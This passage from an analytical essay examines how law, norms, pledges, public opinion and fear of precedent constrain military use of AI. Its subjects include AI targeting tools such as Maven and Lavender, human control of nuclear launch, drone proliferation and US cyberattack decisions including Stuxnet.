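These weapons rules largely don't cover the software that states use most for targeting. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and Maven, which recommends targets to officers, has no weapons of its own. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system. Lawyers can make a similar argument under Article 36, which covers any "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. Even if the software is not reviewed, the officer who approves a target is still bound by the rules on attacks.

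Israel's use of AI in Gaza after October 2023 is the main test case. Its best-known systems are Lavender, which rates people as suspected militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Neither is a frontier model. Most of the detail on Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers.

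| System | Confirmed by officials | Reported by journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Recommends targets quickly for an analyst to check | Many of the targets were family homes |
| Lavender | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | Marked up to 37,000 people; officers often spent about 20 seconds on each; about 10 per cent were errors |
| Maven with Claude in Iran | US forces used "advanced AI tools", and people made the final decisions | Claude worked inside Maven |

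Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 per year previously. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists and says that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the reported numbers are right, officers spent only about 206 hours checking all 37,000 names, at 20 seconds each, and some 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. The officers said they used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The law requires a military to do everything feasible to verify a target, and one that had time to check a second source but chose not to would have difficulty meeting that duty. The 10 per cent error rate does not in itself prove a violation, since human analysts also make mistakes. The same investigation reported that officers could accept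 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, which raises a question of proportionality that better software would not resolve.

The official count of more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days does not show how many came from AI, and the Pentagon has not published how long officers spent on each. The pace alone does not show how carefully each target was reviewed. Two legal advisers, each working 12 hours a day and splitting the roughly 340 daily targets between them, would have about four minutes for each. Twenty advisers would have over 40 minutes, and some targets, such as air defence sites, could have passed a full review before the war.

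What is feasible also depends on the tempo a military chooses. An AI system that saves an hour per target lets a staff either check each target more carefully or attack more of them. Armed forces interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, including military needs, so a fast campaign can make brief checks look reasonable. The strike on the school in Minab is a difficult case for that interpretation, because someone comparing the old intelligence map with newer images might have noticed the mistake. The Pentagon announced an investigation, according to Bloomberg.

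### Automation bias

Automation bias could turn an officer's approval into a formality. It leads people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in a 1999 experiment with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The participants were students, not trained officers, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

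In 2003, US Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The crews had seconds to decide, much less time than a planning staff has.

Training may help officers check an AI's output. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more came closer to relying on it the right amount. This suggests that a short introductory course could make an officer worse at checking the output than no course.

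The effect on a targeting staff could be large. In the surveillance example from the section on reliability, analysts received 198 false alerts and rejected 90 per cent of them, so about 20 got through. If they rejected only 59 per cent, the rate at which the aided students caught what their computer missed, about 81 would get through. A military could measure this by inserting known errors into recommendations during exercises and counting how many its officers catch. No military has published such a count for Maven or Lavender.

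### Whether existing law is enough

The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command. On this view, if people remain responsible, states can apply the existing rules to AI as they did to earlier weapons. The argument works well when people choose the target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A New York Times investigation, described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that the drone's small onboard computer then appeared to select the propane tanks. If the station was a civilian object, the operators broke the law when they sent the drone there, regardless of what the software did next.

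States are responsible for the conduct of their armed forces even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because war crimes generally require intent or, under some definitions, recklessness. An officer who launches an approved weapon and reasonably expects it to hit a tank has probably committed no crime if it hits a bus. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but this rule does not cover the actions of a program, which is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

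Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warned that autonomous weapons could erode accountability. Gaps in accountability predate AI. In 2015 a US aircraft mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. AI could make such gaps more common by dividing one decision among a data supplier, a programmer, an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each of whom makes a small mistake or none.

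Existing law forbids an attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so a truly unpredictable weapon is already unlawful. But states have not agreed on how reliable a weapon must be, under what conditions they should test it or who should see the results. The ICRC accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but wants a treaty to fill such gaps. An army that wants to obey the law can work out most of its duties from the existing rules, but those rules give its opponents and its own public very little means of checking whether it has complied.

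That secrecy also makes it difficult to count law as a constraint. No government is publicly known to have kept a working frontier model out of war because it failed a legal review, but failed reviews would normally stay secret, and lawyers more often limit how forces use a weapon than reject it. The clearest public effect is that states use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles and other military objects, away from civilians. Those uses are easier to justify legally, but they are also easier technically, because software has fewer chances to make a mistake there.

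## International norms

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that states feel some obligation to meet. It may lead a government to hold back from a lawful use of AI because others would consider it wrong. Norms need not be written into treaties, and a treaty may no longer reflect a norm if everyone ignores it.

### How to recognise a norm

Regular behaviour does not prove that a norm exists. If an army has officers approve every air strike, it may do so out of habit, or as a convenient policy that the government will drop once the software makes few enough mistakes to work alone.

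Habits, norms and laws differ in what happens when a state departs from them. When a state drops a habit or a convenient policy, other states have little reason to condemn it, and its government sees nothing to apologise for. A state that breaks a norm usually faces criticism, and it denies the act, hides it or offers an excuse. A breach of law also has formal consequences, such as a duty to make reparation, even if nobody complains.

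There is some evidence of a norm that people should choose targets. US policy does not require a human in the loop, but when asked about AI targeting, the Pentagon said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorists. Both apparently expected the opposite answer to look bad. But the norm may affect what governments say more than what they do.

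### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this. In her account, protest movements, non-nuclear states and diplomacy at the United Nations gradually turned the bomb into a weapon that a respectable government does not use. The taboo first made a nuclear strike more politically damaging, and later kept many leaders from considering one at all.

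In 1945, American officials hardly debated whether to use the atomic bomb. During the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, treated public revulsion at nuclear weapons as an obstacle they wanted to remove. Officials who considered nuclear strikes in Vietnam expected strong condemnation, and by the 1991 Gulf War, officials gave the option little serious attention.

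A rival explanation is that nuclear states are deterred because the victim or its ally could strike back. Deterrence explains the restraint between Washington and Moscow well, but it poorly explains US restraint against Iraq in 1991, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. But nuclear weapons may also have been of little use in that war. General Colin Powell wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert, and that damaging a single division would have taken a considerable number of weapons.

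The best evidence for separating the two explanations would be a case in which a leader believed that a nuclear strike would work and that nobody could retaliate, but rejected it anyway, and private records showed why. None of the American cases meets these conditions. In Korea, for example, officials also worried about a limited stockpile and about losing allies. Fear of losing allies is hard to classify, since a leader who feels no revulsion may still obey a taboo because his allies believe in it.

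The same comparison can be made for AI. Hamas and Iran had little ability to respond in kind to Israeli and American targeting software. A strong norm against such software would have restrained Israel and the United States anyway, but neither showed much restraint. No comparable taboo therefore protects people from AI decision support. No government is publicly known to have rejected an autonomous weapon for hunting people that it thought it could use effectively and without retaliation.

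A norm of human control is harder to uphold than a norm against nuclear use because other states can rarely tell whether a person chose a drone's target, while a nuclear explosion is impossible to hide.

### Norms that grow out of practice

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that states also create norms without negotiating them. Engineers decide which tasks a weapon will do by itself, armies write procedures for using it, and crews get used to their reduced role. After some years of routine use, that role looks normal and governments treat it as adequate human control. Diplomats who later discuss a standard start from what armies already do, so weapons with only partial autonomy can lower the standard before anyone proposes a fully autonomous weapon.

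Their main example is air defence. Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and found that operators often lacked the time or the understanding to question the system's recommendations. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 fit this description. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also fits the argument, because it exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

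Still, navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since about 1980, and for decades this did not lead to automatic fire at people in cities. Governments seem able to accept a practice in one setting without extending it to others. The argument would be stronger if a government defended a new weapon by citing the low level of control in an old one, and other governments accepted the comparison. Targeting software may be the next test. If armies copy the pace of the Iran campaign and few governments object, a review lasting a few minutes could become the accepted standard without a vote.

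### Human control of nuclear launch

The norm with the widest declared support is that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, the US arms control official Paul Dean called this "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and urged China and Russia to match American, British and French commitments, The News International reported. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

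The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the group reviewed in July 2026, lists similar statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, though the statements differ in what they cover. It lists none from North Korea or from Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

| Source of the statement | What people should control |
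|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system |

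The Biden–Xi wording calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow a president to have only ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system, because the president would still make the decision. The 2022 wording might not allow this, because it also covers what informs the decision. None of the statements distinguishes frontier models from the narrower software that could filter radar data. The Arms Control Association also notes that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

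Mexico tried to take the norm further with the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this and to rule out systems that initiate a launch decision on their own. Like other Assembly resolutions of its kind, it is not legally binding.

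The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS, a Singapore institute, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

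The one reason Britain, France and the United States gave for their vote, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), was that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI. In the same paragraph they repeated their own commitment to human control. Their complaint has some basis, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and it leaves out the possibility that AI could make warning systems more accurate. But this omission seems minor when the three already accept the principle of human control. The request to publish how human control works may have bothered them more, although their statement does not mention it.

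Russia's delegate objected to the resolution as a whole, calling it premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He also wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The point about definitions is fair, but Russia itself used undefined terms a few months later when it promised a decisive role for human judgement.

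Some abstainers and supporters shared part of the criticism. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records India's view that AI could improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text should have been more specific about how to ensure human control. Egypt complained that Mexico had weakened the draft to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back".

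The vote therefore shows less disagreement about who should launch nuclear weapons than about who may set and check the rules. Three of the opponents restated the principle while voting against the text, as governments tend to do when they recognise a norm. They rejected the Assembly's version of the principle and its request that they explain how they comply.

The commitments have survived a change of government in Washington. In a May 2026 report for the review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". The following month it rescinded Biden's guidance on the subject, but Congress's policy statement still stands. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the conference ended in May without consensus, so there was no joint text on this. News India Times' *India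 Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India repeated its commitment at the UN on 19 October.

The norm of human control over nuclear launches is a doubtful constraint, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision. A president who hands it to software gives up the most important power of the office and risks starting a war by mistake. In the 1980s the Soviet Union considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it built a version called Perimeter that left the last step to officers in a bunker. Moscow made that choice decades before anyone proposed the current norm, so prudence can produce the same result without it.

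The norm of human control is weakest among the states most tempted to automate nuclear launch, those that fear losing their leaders and a small arsenal in a first strike. North Korea, for example, has not promised human control and voted against the resolution. A 2022 law there orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, though this could refer to a machine or to standing orders for officers.

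### Political pledges on military AI

Governments have also signed broader pledges, none of them legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its signatories promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of weapons, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first text included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other states joined that November left it out.

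The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

| Pledge | Supporters | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
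| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

The 2023 call to action was very general. The Seoul blueprint affirmed human control of nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and the United States signed it (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The declaration from A Coruña, Spain, had 20 principles on matters such as clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

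Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so the text's wording may explain only part of the fall in the number of states endorsing it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government fears that restraint will leave it behind a rival, although all would be safer if all held back.

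The American position changed most. In 2024, a UN committee passed a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions and only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for that resolution but against its successor a year later (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The General Assembly adopted the successor by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

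The 2025 resolution mainly arranged informal talks in Geneva. The United States nevertheless warned in its *Explanation of vote* that the resolution could lead to "centralized control" over AI and over American forces, and called UN attempts to decide AI's future a gross violation of sovereignty. It said it welcomed discussion with other countries outside the UN, but three months later it also declined to sign at REAIM, a non-UN forum, so its objection seems to go beyond the UN's involvement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

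There is little evidence that any of these pledges changed a military decision. The United States had endorsed three of them before it used Maven with Claude in Iran. That use did not clearly violate its pledges, because the Political Declaration sets no limit on the number of targets and no minimum time for reviewing one. Israel also joined the Political Declaration, but the terms are too general for outsiders to say whether the reported use of Lavender, a narrower system, complied with them. Ukraine signed the 2026 declaration during a war in which it relies on drones, which suggests that it did not expect the principles to restrict it much.

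The pledges may still have an effect over time. An officer who wants money for testing can cite them, and a government that signed one has to explain itself if it openly does the opposite. Neither effect would leave much public evidence, and the American reversal shows how easily a new government can abandon such a pledge.

### What the public thinks

Campaigners often cite polls in which most people reject autonomous weapons. An Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, surveyed about 19,000 people in 28 countries. Roughly six in ten opposed using these weapons in war, and about one in five supported it.

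*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on a wider range of uses. Ipsos conducted it online in January 2026 with 9,000 people, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involved lethal force and three did not, and in each group the AI's role ranged from analysis or advice to acting by itself.

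Respondents in every country gave their lowest rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, its average rating on a seven-point scale fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Non-lethal uses scored higher than lethal ones in every country. These results do not show that opinion has softened since the earlier poll, because the new question described a defensive system and asked whether it was appropriate.

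The researchers then estimated what predicted a person's average rating of all six uses, with other factors held constant.

| One point higher on | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Moral opposition to machines that decide to kill | −0.01 |

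A respondent who rated AI's benefits two points higher than another would rate its military uses about 0.9 points higher, while moral opposition made no measurable difference. For the fully autonomous weapon, moral opposition was associated with lower support, with an effect of −0.17 on a common scale, compared with +0.74 for belief in AI's benefits. People who thought AI risky were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it. The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show which attitude causes which. It also left out Israel, Russia and Ukraine.

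Public support for autonomous weapons also depends on the circumstances. In a 2016 study of Americans, Michael Horowitz found that it was higher when respondents read that other countries were developing such weapons or that the weapons would protect US troops. Even the nuclear taboo looks weak in surveys. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that nearly 60 per cent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing 100,000 Iranian civilians if it avoided an invasion in which 20,000 Americans would die. If leaders feel bound by a nuclear taboo, it probably does not come from majority opinion.

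### Do publics constrain governments?

There is some evidence that politicians respond to voters on war in general. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of Israel's parliament hypothetical crises and found them more willing to use force when the public favoured it (*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, 2020). However, it is easier to support an attack in a survey than to order one, and the study did not concern AI. Jungherr and colleagues also did not measure whether public opinion changes policy.

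Germany's dispute over arming drones is a real case involving an older technology. From 2018 Germany leased Israeli Heron TP drones that could carry missiles, but flew them unarmed. Human pilots controlled the drones remotely, so no AI chose targets, but opponents argued that arming them would make killing easier and lead towards autonomous weapons. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, a partner in the governing coalition, withheld their support for arming the drones and called for more public debate. A new coalition agreed to allow armed drones in November 2021, and parliament's budget committee approved the missiles in April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

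Democratic politics delayed a weapon that was available and that the armed forces wanted. One party had the power to block the purchase and used it, though it is unclear how far that party was following voters. The delay lasted only a few years. Russia's invasion may have made the final vote easier, but the coalition had changed its position before the war began.

Voters have fewer chances to object to decision-support software than to autonomous weapons. It usually needs no separate vote in parliament, most people find it more acceptable, and the details that might worry them are secret.

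## Fear of precedent and of retaliation in kind

A government that sees nothing wrong with a weapon may still hold back from using it because of what other states would do next. It may fear setting a precedent that changes what other states think they are allowed to do. Or it may fear reciprocity, in which the victim responds with the same kind of weapon. People often confuse these two fears with each other and with obedience to a norm.

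| Reason for holding back | Whose reaction matters | Does it remain if the act stays secret? | Does it remain if the victim can never hit back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of precedent | Any state that might copy the act | No | Yes |
| Fear of retaliation in kind | The victim and its allies | No | No |
| Obedience to a norm | Nobody's, if the government accepts the norm | Yes | Yes |

*U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret White House directive from 2012, required officials planning a cyberattack to weigh "the risk of retaliation" and, as a separate item, "the establishment of unwelcome norms of international behavior".

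Commentators have been less careful to distinguish fear of precedent from fear of retaliation in kind. In a 2012 speech, *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, President Obama's adviser John Brennan said that American drone strikes were "establishing precedents that other nations may follow". He was worried about other countries, not about al-Qaeda, the target of the strikes, which had no comparable drones. Lawfare's *John Brennan's Speech* nevertheless described this as a concern about reciprocity.

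### The argument from precedent

The case for holding back has four steps, and it collapses if any one of them fails.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Other states will learn of the act | The user keeps it secret |
| The act changes what they think permissible | Someone else has already done it, or they never had any scruples |
| Their conduct depends on what they think permissible | They don't have the weapon, or would use it anyway |
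| Their use costs the first state more than its own use gains | They use it at home or against each other, or the first state needs it badly |

A precedent harms the state that sets it only to the extent that it changes other states' behaviour. In an invented example, a state gains 30 points by using a weapon and would lose 200 if a rival used it. If the state's use raises the chance of the rival's use from 20 to 50 per cent, it adds 60 points to the state's expected loss, and the state should hold back. If the rival would probably have used the weapon anyway, and the chance rises only from 80 to 85 per cent, it adds 10 points, and the state does better to go ahead.

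A rival's explanation is poor evidence that a precedent changed what it did. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, President Putin cited Western support for Kosovo's independence as a precedent, but Russia would probably have taken Crimea without it. Better evidence would be a case where a state had the weapon and a reason to use it, but used it only after the precedent was set.

### American drone strikes

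The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan in October 2001. These drones long predate frontier AI and were not autonomous weapons, since pilots flew them remotely and people chose the targets. They are still the best test of the precedent argument because one state went first, others watched for two decades, and officials said openly that they worried other states would imitate the United States.

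The United States itself had Israel's example of targeted killing to follow. In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel publicly condemned the killings of suspected militants there as extrajudicial. Sixteen months later, a CIA drone killed a group of suspected al-Qaeda members in a car in Yemen. The attacks of 11 September explain that strike much better than Israel's example does, though the example may have made the decision a little easier.

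Brennan argued that the United States had to meet high standards in targeted killing if it wanted others to do so: "We cannot expect of others what we will not do ourselves." He did not conclude that it should stop. Human Rights Watch's *US Targeted Killing Policy Disregards Human Rights Law* (2012) objected that he presented important limits, such as preferring capture where feasible, as choices rather than legal duties. By his own reasoning this was a serious weakness, because a government that copied the American position could drop the same limits whenever it liked.

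In May 2013 Obama approved rules for strikes outside active war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt.

It is hard to tell how much fear of precedent contributed to these rules, because Obama also faced criticism over civilian deaths and strikes in Pakistan had been falling since 2010. The rules probably did restrain the military. American strikes in Yemen rose sharply in 2017, when President Trump exempted parts of the country from the rules, which he later replaced with looser ones. But Trump also wanted a more aggressive campaign, so the change in the rules cannot explain the whole increase.

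### Who followed, and why

By 2020 many other governments had used armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) lists Turkey's strikes on the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria's on Boko Haram and Iraq's on Islamic State. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used drones in Yemen and Libya, and Azerbaijan used them in its war with Armenia.

Most of these governments would have thought such attacks permissible without an American example. Nigeria and Iraq were already bombing insurgents on their own territory from crewed aircraft, and Turkey had been sending jets against Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq since the 1980s. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counts 15 states that have used large armed drones within their own borders, and fewer that have used them in other countries.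 Fewer states have copied the most controversial American practice, killing individuals abroad and away from any battlefield.

Britain is a better example of a state that may have followed the American precedent. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet authorised military action. Prime Minister David Cameron called it the first such strike in modern times in a country where Britain was not at war, and justified it as self-defence against a man planning attacks at home. The United States had been using a similar argument for years. But Britain had its own reason to act, and nobody can say whether it would have held back without the American precedent.

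China had the means and motive to follow the American example of drone strikes in one case, but chose not to. A senior Chinese police official said in 2013 that his force had considered using a drone loaded with explosives to kill Naw Kham, a drug lord in Myanmar wanted for the murder of 13 Chinese sailors. The authorities rejected the plan because they wanted him alive, and later put him on trial.

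### Export controls

The United States also tried to limit who could get armed drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement between 35 states that dates from 1987, aims to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category includes drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of them.

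For years the United States supplied armed drones to very few allies. Britain received them in 2007 and France only in 2019, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). The Netherlands, Spain and Italy have since armed drones they bought from the United States.

Other sellers had more freedom. China never joined the MTCR. Turkey did, but its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the threshold. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the regime helped China enter the drone market, where its customers included Nigeria. Turkey then took much of that market from China, and Iranian drones reached the wars in Ethiopia, Sudan and Ukraine.

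The United States responded by loosening its own limits. In 2020 it decided to treat some drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to a less restricted category (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). A US official told Reuters that the aim was to become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

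CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* supports selling more American missiles and drones, and calls their targeted spread "part of the solution". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that other observers want to keep the regime's standards, which are widely regarded as effective. The regime may well have worked against large missiles but done little about drones, which more countries can build and often fall below its threshold. Once buyers had other suppliers, a customer refused by the United States got drones anyway, and the United States lost the sale and some influence over how the drones were used.

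### Example or supply?

Statistical studies of which countries acquire drones give more weight to threats and sellers than to permission. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017) introduced the first systematic dataset on the spread of all kinds of drones. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, although threats did not fully explain which countries did.

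Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied armed drones from 1994 to 2019 in *Who's prone to drone?* (2022). Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to its pursuit of armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into the export market.

Non-democracies in particular moved ahead after 2011, and a new seller willing to supply them explains this better than a new sense of what was permissible, because every government could read about American strikes. More recent figures also fit the supply explanation. Of the more than 40 states that now operate large armed drones, 22 acquired them after the start of 2021, two decades after the first American strikes but soon after Turkish drones had helped Azerbaijan win its war.

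Buyers may have learned from that war that drones work, which is different from learning that they are acceptable. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, compared 18 states that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and found that drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. If governments noticed the same pattern, they had a practical reason to buy. American strikes could also have encouraged imitation by drawing attention to the technology, even if no government changed its mind about what was right.

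These studies explain who obtained drones but not what the owners thought they were allowed to do with them. Sales records, such as CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which tracks transfers from 1995 to September 2023, cannot show that either. American practice may have influenced how Britain and others justified strikes abroad while having little effect on how many states bought drones.

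The last step of the argument, that imitation would harm the United States more than its own strikes helped it, is also doubtful for drones. Most of the new users attacked insurgents at home or neighbouring countries, so people there suffered most of the harm. Iran is the main exception, since a militia it backs killed three American soldiers in Jordan with an attack drone in January 2024. But Iran reportedly fitted rockets to drones in its war with Iraq in the 1980s, so it is unlikely to have got the idea from the Predator.

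### Cyberattacks that Washington called off

Cyber operations are a useful second test because a state can often hide them. They also show how easily other reasons for restraint can be mistaken for fear of precedent.

Fear of direct damage, rather than of imitators, stopped a 2003 plan by the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies to freeze billions of dollars in Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before invading Iraq. Markoff and Shanker (2009) report in *Halted '03 Iraq Plan Illustrates U.S. Fear of Cyberwar Risk* that the plan never won approval because officials feared it would cause financial chaos as far away as Europe and perhaps the United States.

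In March 2011, the Obama administration considered disabling Libya's air defences with a cyberattack. *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya* (Schmitt and Shanker, 2011) reports that officials and some military officers feared Russia or China would take it as a precedent for attacks of their own. But senior officials said a central reason for rejecting the plan was that the attack might not have been ready in time to save Benghazi. Others did not want to reveal American capabilities over a minor threat, and lawyers could not agree on whether the president would have to inform Congress. A defence official told AFP (2011) that the administration was never "close to pulling the trigger".

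The planners' lack of time might have stopped the cyberattack even if nobody had worried about precedent. The United States also had a good alternative in missiles and aircraft, which it used to destroy the air defences. Weeks later, officials rejected a much narrower cyberattack on Pakistani radars for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, and used radar-evading helicopters instead.

Brookings' *Quick Thoughts on the U.S. Government's Refusal to Use Cyberattacks in Libya* questions whether holding back would have influenced anyone. China and Russia needed no encouragement, and if they had later cited an American attack on Libya to justify their own, it would probably have been a pretext. The United States would not have been breaking a taboo either, because Russia had already used cyberattacks in its conflict with Georgia, Israel had reportedly shut down Syrian air defences, and someone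 had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme with the Stuxnet computer worm.

### Stuxnet

The United States carried out the attack with Israel, according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with unnamed officials. The operation began under President George W. Bush. Spy software first mapped the computers that controlled the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The worm then changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while operators in the control room saw recordings of normal operation.

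*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case for the ICRC, reproduces a technical analysis of one attack sequence. The worm raised the frequency driving the centrifuges from 1,064 hertz to as much as 1,410 for 15 minutes, then left them alone for about 27 days. It then slowed them for 50 minutes and, after another 27 days, started again. The Iranians at first blamed bad parts or incompetent staff.

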